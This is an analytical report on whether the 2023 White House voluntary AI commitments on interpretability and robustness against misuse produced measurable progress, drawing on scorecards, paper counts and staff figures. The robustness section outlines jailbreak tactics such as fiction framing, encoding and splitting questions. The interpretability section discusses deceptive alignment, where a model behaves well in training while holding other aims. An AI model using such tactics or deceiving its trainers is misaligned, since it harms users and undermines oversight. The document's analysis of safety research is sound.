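# Voluntary AI industry commitments on interpretability and robustness against misuse, and whether they produce measurable progress

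## What the companies promised and how progress could be measured

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary public commitments to the White House, and by July 2024 sixteen companies had signed them. A company that breaks a commitment faces no legal penalty for that alone. In one sentence, the research clause, the companies promised to advance work on the "interpretability of AI systems' decision-making processes" and on the "robustness of AI systems against misuse". Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Robustness against misuse is how well a model and the safeguards around it keep refusing to give harmful help when someone tries hard to get it.

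Such a promise has produced measurable progress only if the research has advanced since 2023 and the promise contributed to that advance. Even good evidence of an advance may not show that the promise contributed, because research fields also grow for reasons unrelated to the White House.

### The text and its signatories

The promise to advance research on interpretability and robustness against misuse comes near the end of the first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). That commitment is mainly about red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail. The companies promised to red-team their major new models, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the effects of models using tools or acting on other systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. The research is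 meant to support this testing. Its placement makes sense, because interpretability can help testers see why a model failed, and work on robustness can help developers fix the weaknesses that testers find.

The government's fact sheet of 21 July 2023, which survives in an online archive of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), summarizes each of the eight commitments in a few lines and includes neither half of the clause. The nearest item is research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, a statement welcoming the news from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, highlights red-teaming and information sharing but also leaves out the clause. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the sentence in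 full.

Sixteen companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. In September the White House (2023) announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House (2024) reported on 26 July 2024 that Apple had also signed. Some of these companies train the most capable models in the world, while others mostly build on models they didn't train, but all of them accepted the same sentence about research.

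The definition of the models covered changed between the first and second rounds. In July, commitments that concerned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as reference points. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the threshold to the signing company's own most powerful model. A smaller developer such as Cohere might therefore produce a model that fell short of GPT-4, and so escaped the July definition, but counted under the September one. The definitions may matter little for the research clause, because it concerns AI systems in general and names no particular model. On a plain reading, a company could keep that promise with work on small or old models.

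The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House described them in July as a first step towards binding obligations and in September as a bridge to government action. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in the autumn, and his successor later rescinded it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the companies' pledges. The pledges therefore remain in place, with no set end date.

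### What the clause leaves open

The research clause has no metric, deadline or budget, whereas a research contract would normally set a sum of money, a date and some description of what counts as delivery. The clause's wording is also ambiguous. "Advancing" a field can mean funding it, publishing in it or making progress, and a company that published one modest paper a year could credibly claim the first two. The word "ongoing" implies that the research was already under way.

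The companies promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. They also promised a report, now usually called a system card, on each significant new model within scope, covering its safety evaluations, main limitations, effects on society and adversarial testing results. Readers can learn from a system card how one model held up under attack, which bears on robustness. But the report doesn't have to cover research, including how many people a company has working on it, what they tried, or what failed. Companies that write about these things do so by choice. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a public page on how it is meeting its various pledges, last updated in July 2026.

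The whole document is vague. Wang and colleagues find that none of the eight commitments specifies what would count as satisfactory conduct, and that the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. Robert Seamans of New York University's Stern School of Business noted in 2023 that there was no means of enforcement if a company did not comply. The companies also promised bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. A year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a bounty could leave out many problems with the models and still arguably comply. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta did leave out jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model to give help it was built to refuse. The research clause is even vaguer, because it does not specify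 anything, such as a bounty, that a company either has or lacks.

The research clause covers both robustness and interpretability, but the rest of the document supports robustness more. Besides the bounties, the companies promised to work towards sharing information about attempts to get around safeguards, meaning any measures that stop or detect misuse. The document mentions interpretability only once, in the research clause, and no other commitment specifies anything for a company to do about it.

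The gap has affected attempts to check compliance. To score the signatories, Wang and colleagues turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, but none comes from the research clause. The closest is whether a company advances AI safety research at all, a phrase from the seventh commitment, so a company could pass it without having studied interpretability or robustness against misuse. Later pledges, including the Seoul summit commitments of 2024 and the White House accord of 2026, have supplied some of the missing parts.

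### Interpretability

Engineers design a language model's training procedure, but nobody designs how the billions of numbers it produces work together to generate the model's behaviour. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares this to growing a plant, where the grower controls the water, light and trellis but not the exact shape. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he is describing his own products, but academic researchers give a similar account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

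Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model arrives at its answers. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model answers Austin. It may do so because the words Dallas and Austin often appeared close together in its training text, or there may be an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas. To find out, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that match an idea a person would recognise, and for circuits, which are the connections through which some features activate others. Amodei reports that in this case the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" activated Austin.

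Researchers can also turn a feature up or down once they have found it, and watch what changes. Anthropic's staff turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This kind of test is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the model's internals, because a wrong explanation would probably have led researchers to predict the wrong change.

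Interpretability matters for safety because a model's behaviour can mislead. Barez and colleagues argue that the standard methods, red-teaming and training on human feedback, cannot be relied on against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers wish during training but has different aims. More behavioural tests may not expose such a model, because it would behave well in those too. Amodei compares the problem to trying to identify a terrorist by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers are not quite useless, but nobody would depend on them. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, they would have evidence that did not depend on the model's own account of itself. This is still largely a hope, and Amodei concedes that there is a gap between the theory and its practical value.

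### Robustness against misuse

A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to answer a harmful question it would otherwise refuse. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, the user might try asking for a scene from a novel in which a virologist explains the procedure, putting the question in code, or splitting it into ten innocent-looking questions and asking them in separate conversations. A trick that works across many harmful questions is called a universal jailbreak, and it is much more useful to an attacker, who needs to find it only once.

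To guard against misuse, a company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add a classifier (a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it judges harmful), check who holds an account, or monitor use for suspicious patterns. Robustness depends on the whole set of defenses, so a model that is hard to misuse on its maker's website may be easy to misuse once someone downloads it and removes the classifier.

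Average refusal rates are a misleading measure of robustness against misuse. A system that refuses 99 out of 100 phrasings of a dangerous request has a high average but gives almost no protection against someone prepared to try all 100. A company also can't show that it has fixed every vulnerability because, according to Amodei, the number of ways to trick a model is huge and the only way to learn that a jailbreak exists is to find it. A claim of robustness therefore means little without an account of who attacked the system, for how long and with what access, since the system may be unbroken only because no skilled attacker has tried.

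This half of the clause addresses the fear that models will help people make biological or cyber weapons in ways that go beyond what they could already find on the internet. A jailbreak of a model that knows little chemistry does little more than embarrass its developer, but the risk grows as models become more capable. Amodei suggests that interpretability, the other half of the clause, could help here, because researchers who could see inside a model might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

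### Five levels of progress

"Progress" in either field can mean at least five things, and a company may make a lot of progress in one sense and none in another. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Level | Interpretability | Robustness against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: staff, money, computing power | A company hires twenty researchers to study the insides of its models | A company sets aside computing power for automated attacks on its own models |
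| Outputs: papers, tools | Researchers publish a method for finding features in a commercial model | Researchers publish a new classifier, or a collection of jailbreaks for others to test against |
| Performance of methods in tests | Investigators with the method find a fault planted in a model more often than investigators without it | Skilled attackers need forty hours to break a system that used to take them one |
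| Use in release decisions | A company delays a model because its internal workings show signs of deception | A company holds a model back until its safeguards withstand an outside attack |
| Harm prevented | A model that would have deceived its users never reaches them | A would-be poisoner gets nothing useful and gives up |

The levels of progress that are easiest to measure are the least connected to the outcomes people care about. Anyone can count published papers, but it is nearly impossible to know whether a safeguard prevented an attack, since the attack did not happen and perhaps nobody had planned one.

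Success at one level also does not guarantee success at the next. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, which is an impressive output. However, Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the 30 million are at most about three per cent of the total, and researchers cannot tell from the count whether they include anything that matters for safety. To find out, researchers have to test the method on a task with a known answer and measure how often it succeeds, which is the third level.

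Good test results may not change what a company sells. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments do not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or whether senior staff must hear those results before deciding. The research clause leaves a similar gap, since a company could develop and publish an excellent method for detecting deception but never use it on a product.

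Progress at the third level is also harder to measure because the models keep changing. A method that explains half of what a 2023 model does may explain a tenth of what a 2026 model does, even after three years of improvement, and Barez and colleagues warn that the interpretability gap may widen as models grow. Attackers learn too, so a safeguard can get better every year and still fall to the best current attack. Safety depends on whether a method keeps up with these changes, which it can fail to do even while improving.

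On a literal reading, the companies promised research, which covers the table's levels for inputs and outputs, and perhaps performance in tests. The White House's stated aim was safe products, which requires the next two levels down, so a company could fully keep its promise without meeting that aim.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

If one of the five measures rises after July 2023, we cannot credit the rise to the pledge unless we know what the company would have done without it. There are good reasons to think that many signatories would have done much the same.

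Interpretability research began long before the companies made their commitments. Barez and colleagues trace attempts to understand what neural networks learn back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 papers and earlier. By 2014 researchers were visualising what the layers of an image-recognition network responded to, and in 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out a programme for explaining networks circuit by circuit. Amodei recounts that Olah pursued this work at Google and then at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founders made it central to their new company and applied it to language models in 2021. Three of the seven first signatories thus had a history in the subject before the White House asked for it. Work on misuse also predated the commitments, and Barez and colleagues cite 2022 papers on red-teaming language models and on training them to be safe.

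Companies also have commercial reasons to work on interpretability and robustness. The commitments themselves state that "robust red-teaming is essential for building successful products". Some buyers need models whose decisions can be explained. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. He says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, and invites competitors who dislike that prospect to invest in it themselves.

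In 2023, Seamans thought companies were probably already doing some of what they had promised. On the first anniversary of the commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Red-teaming and watermarking of AI-generated content had increased. But it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway, according to *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, the Benton Institute's digest of her article.

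In a hypothetical case, the signatories together publish 40 papers on interpretability and robustness in 2022 and 80 in 2024. A press release could truthfully say that their output doubled. Over the same two years, companies and universities that signed nothing go from 100 papers to 200. If the signatories had grown at the same rate as everyone else, they would have published 40 × 2 = 80 papers, which is what they did publish. The surplus that might be due to the pledge is therefore 80 − 80 = 0. The field has advanced, at least in output, but none of that growth can be credited to the pledge.

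The evidence for the pledge would be stronger if the others' output had grown only from 100 papers to 120, a rise of a fifth. The signatories' expected output would then have been 40 × 1.2 = 48 papers, leaving 32 of their 80 to explain. The pledge might explain them, but so might the investment boom, since the signatories include some of the richest companies in the world and were hiring researchers of every kind. Earlier data would help to separate the two explanations. If the signatories had already doubled their output from 20 papers to 40 between 2020 and 2022, the next doubling would only continue that trend.

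Equal growth does not prove that the pledge had no effect, either. A promise made at the White House may have drawn students and funders to the subject, and some of the resulting papers would have come from universities that signed nothing. The comparison group would then have grown partly because of the pledge, and the calculation would miss that effect. A pledge might also work by preventing cuts. If competition would otherwise have pushed a company to halve its safety team, keeping the team the same size is a success, even though the data would show no growth.

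The order in which companies signed is of limited help in judging whether the commitments caused progress. Seven companies signed in July 2023 and eight more in September, and two months is too short for research programmes to diverge. Apple signed a year after the first group, but it is a single, unusual company. A signatory that had done little work on interpretability or robustness against misuse before it signed would be a more promising case. If it then set up a new team, habit would explain that less well than it would explain another good year for Anthropic's team, although commercial motives could still be the cause.

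The most direct evidence of whether the commitments changed the companies' practices would be their budgets and hiring plans from before and after they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges include a way to hold companies accountable, such as a report six months after signing on what each company did for each commitment, so that readers could tell whether anything had changed. The White House asked for no such report in 2023.

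## Scorecards built from public documents

Without official reports on compliance, outsiders have had to piece together what the signatories did, mostly from what the companies chose to publish. Wang and colleagues published the most thorough attempt in October 2025, covering all sixteen companies and all eight commitments. Journalists and safety groups have made other assessments with different methods. These assessments are useful for comparing companies, but they offer little evidence on whether interpretability and robustness against misuse have advanced.

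### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators, with two to seven indicators per commitment, for a total of 480 scores. They gathered blog posts, research papers, system cards and policies that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It scored 0 if the documents didn't show this or if the researchers found none, so a 0 can mean that the company didn't act or that it acted without disclosing it.

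Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. They describe the 75.6% rate as substantial agreement, but it is about midway between full agreement and the roughly 50% expected if each scorer had answered "yes" at random half the time. They attribute the disagreements mainly to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and the uneven detail of the companies' documents, which seems fair.

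The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%. Wang and colleagues give 52%, 53% and 54% in different versions of their abstract, but 53.3% matches their table of individual scores. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned each company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Those two points account for 6.7 percentage points of the gap, so most of it must have other causes.

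Early signatories also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap mostly reflects which companies the White House approached first rather than any effect of signing.

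Companies received some points for commitments that did not apply to them. Eight companies whose flagship models generate neither sound nor pictures automatically received all four points for watermarking. Palantir, which does not seem to develop frontier models, received all three points for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without these 35 points, the companies earned 221 out of a possible 445, or just under half.

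Palantir's three points also explain why Wang and colleagues give the average for model-weight security as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. With Palantir's points, the companies have 11 out of 48, which is 22.9%. Without them, they have 8 out of 48, which is 17%. The lower figure is the better one because it counts points only for companies that showed some evidence of protecting their weights.

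### The indicator closest to the research clause

The indicator closest to the research clause is "Advance AI safety research", which comes from the seventh commitment, on societal risks. A company passed if it produced research, or developed research tools for building safeguards and evaluating safety. Twelve of the sixteen companies passed.

| Company | Score | Ground for the score |
|---|---|---|
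| Amazon | 1 | Developed and shared tools for safeguards and safety evaluations |
| Anthropic | 1 | Described its research directions, including interpretability |
| Apple | 1 | Published papers on AI safety |
| Cohere | 1 | Supported a research grant programme and allowed adversarial attacks on its system |
| Google | 1 | Regularly published and funded safety research |
| IBM | 1 | Regularly published safety research |
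| Meta | 1 | Released safety tools and evaluations, and published research |
| Microsoft | 1 | Released safety tools |
| Nvidia | 1 | Released a toolkit for building safer chatbots |
| OpenAI | 1 | Wrote its Preparedness Framework |
| Salesforce | 1 | Published research on safety evaluations and a library for auditing models |
| Scale AI | 1 | Built a benchmark on weapons of mass destruction |
| Adobe | 0 | Did research on fairness, which did not count |
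| Inflection | 0 | Joined a safety working group but showed no contribution of its own |
| Palantir | 0 | No evidence found |
| Stability AI | 0 | Released model weights that others could study, but showed no safety research |

Companies earned the same point for very different things. Anthropic is the only company whose score was justified by any mention of interpretability, and it passed for describing what it planned to study. Amazon's tools and Scale AI's benchmark have more to do with misuse. OpenAI passed for its safety framework, which is a company policy and hardly research in the usual sense. Adobe failed because Wang and colleagues did not count fairness research as safety research, even though the title of the seventh commitment lists "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" as a research subject.

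Apple's score records only that the company published papers. The paper Wang and colleagues cite is about making a language model less toxic by damping particular neurons, which arguably touches on interpretability. A reader interested in the research clause would also want to know whether the technique worked and whether Apple used it in a product, but the score doesn't cover either.

A score of this kind measures activity. On the five levels of progress, most of the twelve companies passed for outputs, such as papers and tools, and Anthropic passed for a plan. A company whose research had failed completely would still pass if it had published the work. The indicator also can't show improvement, since a company that scored 1 for one toolkit in 2023 would still score 1 after ten years of major advances. Detecting progress requires measuring the same thing at least twice, and Wang and colleagues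 measured it only once.

The scores also don't separate work done after the pledge from work done before it. The automated search covered documents from the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, and some points were given for even older work, which the pledge can't have prompted. Meta earned two points, for supporting AI education and for applying AI to climate change, based on pages from 2022. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children based on a page from 2019.

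Robustness against misuse is covered slightly better, because other indicators are related to it. One is whether a company reports the results of adversarial testing, and five companies passed: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. But a company passes by publishing the results, whatever they are, so one whose model failed every test would earn the same point as one whose model resisted every attack.

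### Asking the companies, and asking their critics

Other reviewers have tried to look beyond published documents. For MIT Technology Review, Melissa Heikkilä questioned the original signatories on the anniversary of their commitments. Wang and colleagues summarise her findings as showing that the companies that replied had invested in safety research, but with less evidence of progress on sharing information and public reporting. Direct questions can reveal work that a company never published, but the answers were brief and each company chose how to describe itself. For the research clause, the answers provide evidence of inputs but don't specify how much any company spent or on what.

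The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, combined the two methods by collecting what the companies had made public and then writing to them for more. On 18 December 2024, for example, it asked Amazon to provide a statement by 16 January on its progress towards the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections.

Transformer relied more on outside critics, and its findings sometimes conflict with the scorecard. Zach Stein-Perlman told its reporter in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues apparently reached the opposite conclusion about the same programme. Citing a page from 2023, they gave OpenAI both points for bounties on the ground that it had extended the programme to model issues. Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into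 one week. Wang and colleagues, who excluded press reports, gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, largely because of its documents on a later model, o1.

Neither assessment found evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta told Transformer that it does test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which are arguably a step towards self-copying. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, raised a problem for every method: even when a company says it did thorough red-teaming, outsiders don't know what it tested for or what it found. Transformer's review doesn't cover interpretability.

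Stein-Perlman (2025) also ran his own scorecard, AI Lab Watch, with a much tougher standard. He listed what he thought companies should do to avert catastrophe, whether or not they had promised it, and gave each company a percentage. One category was preparation to prevent catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach through a company's servers, once models can enable such harm. The seven companies scored in this category got between 0% and 14%, and three got zero.

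These scores differ sharply from the 83% and 80% that OpenAI and Anthropic received from Wang and colleagues because the two scorecards measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for the minimum evidence that a company had acted on a promise, while Stein-Perlman gave credit for being ready for a danger. A company can easily act on a promise without coming close to being ready. His percentages are therefore more informative about robustness, although they rest on one person's reading of public information about the companies' preparations. He stopped updating them in September 2025, when he gave up maintaining the site.

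### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the only one of these projects that still appears regularly. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, and added the answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade for each domain, weighting the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

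Four of the nine companies had signed the White House commitments (counting Google DeepMind as Google), and they took the top four places. They averaged 2.07, against 0.64 for the five that had not signed. The pledge probably didn't cause this gap, because the White House had approached companies that were already prominent, most of them American, whereas three of the five non-signatories are Chinese and one is French. The institute warns that Chinese companies are hard to compare with American ones because they face different rules and expectations about disclosure. Its indicators include later pledges, such as those from the Seoul summit, but not the 2023 White House commitments.

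Interpretability counts toward an indicator called "Technical AI Safety Research", which tracks whether companies publish research relevant to extreme risks. The institute uses Stein-Perlman's list of publications and adds newer ones. The indicator is one of four in the existential safety domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and everyone else got F. The experts graded only the domain as a whole, so neither research nor interpretability has its own grade. A company could double its output of interpretability papers and still keep its D+ if the experts thought its overall plan for controlling advanced AI was poor.

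One of the experts doubts that interpretability deserves so much weight, because "detection is not prevention" and seeing a dangerous aim inside a model does not remove it. The reviewer adds that interpretability deals with most problems but not all, and that focusing on the inside of the model leaves out the circumstances in which people use it. The institute therefore advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as interpretability. These are reasonable objections to relying on interpretability as the main safety strategy, but they do not bear on whether the methods have improved since 2023. Detection can also still be useful if a company is willing to hold back a model that fails.

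The Index has more on misuse. Its current harms domain includes results from outside benchmarks, some of which test whether models resist misuse, and an indicator on whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. This is evidence about how systems behave, which Wang and colleagues did not collect. Anthropic got a B- in this domain, and one reviewer praised its "good benchmark robustness". But the grade also covers watermarking, privacy, military contracts and lawsuits over suicides, so it can't be used to measure robustness.

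The benchmarks can also make models look safer than they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use on a safety benchmark called AILuminate, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. The institute's reviewers made a similar complaint, calling a pass on such benchmarks "basic functionality".

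Because the Future of Life Institute repeats its assessment, the scores can at least show change. Seven companies appear in both the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 edition, and six of them improved. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32, while Anthropic rose only from 2.64 to 2.66. xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65.

Over the shorter period from winter 2025 to summer 2026, four of the eight companies graded both times dropped to a lower letter grade and only Meta rose. Between the two gradings, the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and one new expert joined the panel. A company's grade could therefore fall without any change in its research or safeguards. This makes the grades much less useful for tracking progress in a research field than repeated results from one fixed test.

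### Rewarding disclosure

Scorecards do have advantages. Wang and colleagues published a reason for each of their 480 scores, so a company can dispute any of them and another team could repeat the exercise with the same criteria. A low score is also more embarrassing than a vague complaint. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older scorecard, which ranked technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. She examined internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. This is decent evidence that scorecards are useful for campaigning, but weaker evidence that they change what companies do.

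The pressure to disclose has had mixed results. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, but xAI, for the first time, did not. Wang and colleagues present Anthropic's public page on its pledges as an example for the other companies to follow.

The main objection is that scorecards reward companies for writing things down. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored 0 for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered the right risks. A fuller description of the same exercises might have earned the point. The distortion could be larger for the clause on advancing safety research, where a company with forty interpretability researchers who published nothing would score 0, while a company with one employee and a public toolkit would score 1.

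Wang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the commitments were public and that the companies say they favour transparency. They concede that the companies promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and that too much openness about how a company guards its model weights could help thieves. A detailed account of a misuse classifier's weak points would likewise help anyone trying to get past it. Companies therefore have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company that withholds it is careful or idle. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot separate poor transparency from poor practice, and it also has to assume that what companies report is true.

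A high rank does not mean that a company keeps its promises, either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the top four places in the latest Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Index's reviewers found all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

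## Counts of research papers, staff and computing power

A company that promises to advance research might be expected to at least do more of it. The scorecards don't measure how much research companies do, but other researchers have counted papers, and there are less complete figures on staff, money and computing power. These counts and figures show plenty of work on interpretability and robustness, but none shows an increase that began with the pledge.

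### Papers

The count that most clearly separates interpretability from robustness against misuse is now more than two years old. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a large public archive of preprints, for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They kept 80 papers that were relevant to building AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and that either appeared on a company's own site or had a first author who worked there. They sorted each paper by its title and abstract into the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check the results.

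Nineteen papers (24%) were about interpretability and 10 (13%) were about robustness. The largest category, with 31, was about improving the human feedback used to train models. Ten is probably too high for robustness against misuse, because the category includes work on models that meet unfamiliar situations, such as a driverless car that comes across an oddly shaped stop sign. But some work on misuse may be in other categories, which include two papers on making models deliberately worse at dangerous tasks and nine on safety evaluations.

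Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, or 63% or 71% of them, depending on which of Delaney and colleagues' two totals (19 or 17) is correct. They suggest that interpretability research may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all AI companies share. OpenAI and Google agreed to the same sentence about research as Anthropic in the White House commitments, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind together wrote at most seven interpretability papers in 31 months. Almost 19 of those months came before the commitments, and Delaney and colleagues' totals cover the whole period, so they can't show whether output rose afterwards. All three companies signed the commitments, so there is also no comparison group.

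Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, cover a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025, and include a comparison group. They collected papers on generative AI from five companies, all among the first seven signatories, and from six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 9,439 papers to 1,178 on safety and reliability, and another model to sort these into eight categories. After dividing the credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions, they found that safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The universities had not signed any commitments, so this is the closest thing available to a comparison of signatories with non-signatories. But both percentages cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the companies began publishing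 more safety research after signing or had always published more than the universities.

Overall publishing on generative AI seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, but Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably less. In the companies' safety research, Strauss and colleagues single out growth in testing and in alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), but not in interpretability.

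Misuse is hard to find in their categories. Adversarial attacks come under privacy and security, while phishing and ransomware come under risks after release. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. Judging by their titles, two are about screening Google's advertisements, one is about open-source software projects and one is about toxic posts. None seems to be about stopping people from misusing a chatbot.

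More recent counts cover the whole field instead of particular companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same years, the combined share for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The paper's explanation is that red-teaming and safeguards grew as companies released chat models. This is a plausible cause unrelated to any pledge, since a company with a popular chatbot has its own reason to prevent misuse.

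The number of interpretability papers very likely grew between 2020 and 2025, even though their share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. It grew if the total number of safety papers rose by more than 72% (55.9 ÷ 32.5 = 1.72). The 2020 share is also unreliable, because shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers and the 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34.

Paper counts also depend on what each label covers, and a field can publish many papers on "robustness" without doing much about misuse. The counts in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) include 119 papers on automated interpretability and 66 on circuit analysis. Under robustness, they include 131 on adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it on its failures, and 59 on outlier detection, which identifies inputs unlike the rest of the data. Such inputs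 may come from a faulty camera as easily as from an attempt to poison the data.

### Minor papers and missing ones

A count gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. Researchers usually correct for this with citations, which change the comparison considerably. In Strauss and colleagues' data, OpenAI had only 64 generative AI papers after the adjustment for joint authorship, against 828 for Stanford. Yet OpenAI's papers had 17,709 citations, more than any of the six universities except Stanford. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, Anthropic's 131 and the universities' 22.

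Citation counts can be badly wrong, though. Strauss and colleagues note that their data appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The data included only an earlier version, with no citations recorded. Adding the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters. Citations also measure attention, which a safety technique may attract because it makes a chatbot more useful.

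The other problem is that companies don't publish all their research. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness, where publishing can help attackers, and less likely for interpretability. Some of the gap between 19 papers and 10 may therefore reflect what companies were willing to publish rather than how much research they did. Companies may also keep results from competitors or not bother to write them up.

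Commercial secrecy may have grown since the pledge. Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind was slowing its research releases to keep a competitive edge. They add that DeepMind, once purely a research laboratory, now also runs a product, Gemini. Its falling paper count could therefore reflect less research, more secrecy or both. Even a rising count wouldn't show what the companies would have published if they had signed nothing.

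### Staff, grants and tools

Staff figures would avoid some of these problems because they would include researchers who publish nothing. But companies seldom say how many people work on interpretability or misuse. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety leaves out misuse. It lists teams and some of their members at each large company, including an interpretability team and a robustness team at OpenAI, but gives no team sizes. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on improving models by adjusting their outputs. Most large laboratories do that work as part of preparing a model for customers, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many people they would employ for safety alone.

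Outside estimates of staff are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 25 full-time staff at one institute, but a reader from that institute complained that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant questions. The reader also asked why the lists included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. Some estimates of company teams are derived from published research, so they are not independent of the paper counts.

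Limited evidence suggests that non-signatories invest less in safety. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no sign that xAI, which did not sign the White House commitments, had a meaningful safety team. However, one company is a weak comparison group, and xAI differs from the signatories in many other ways.

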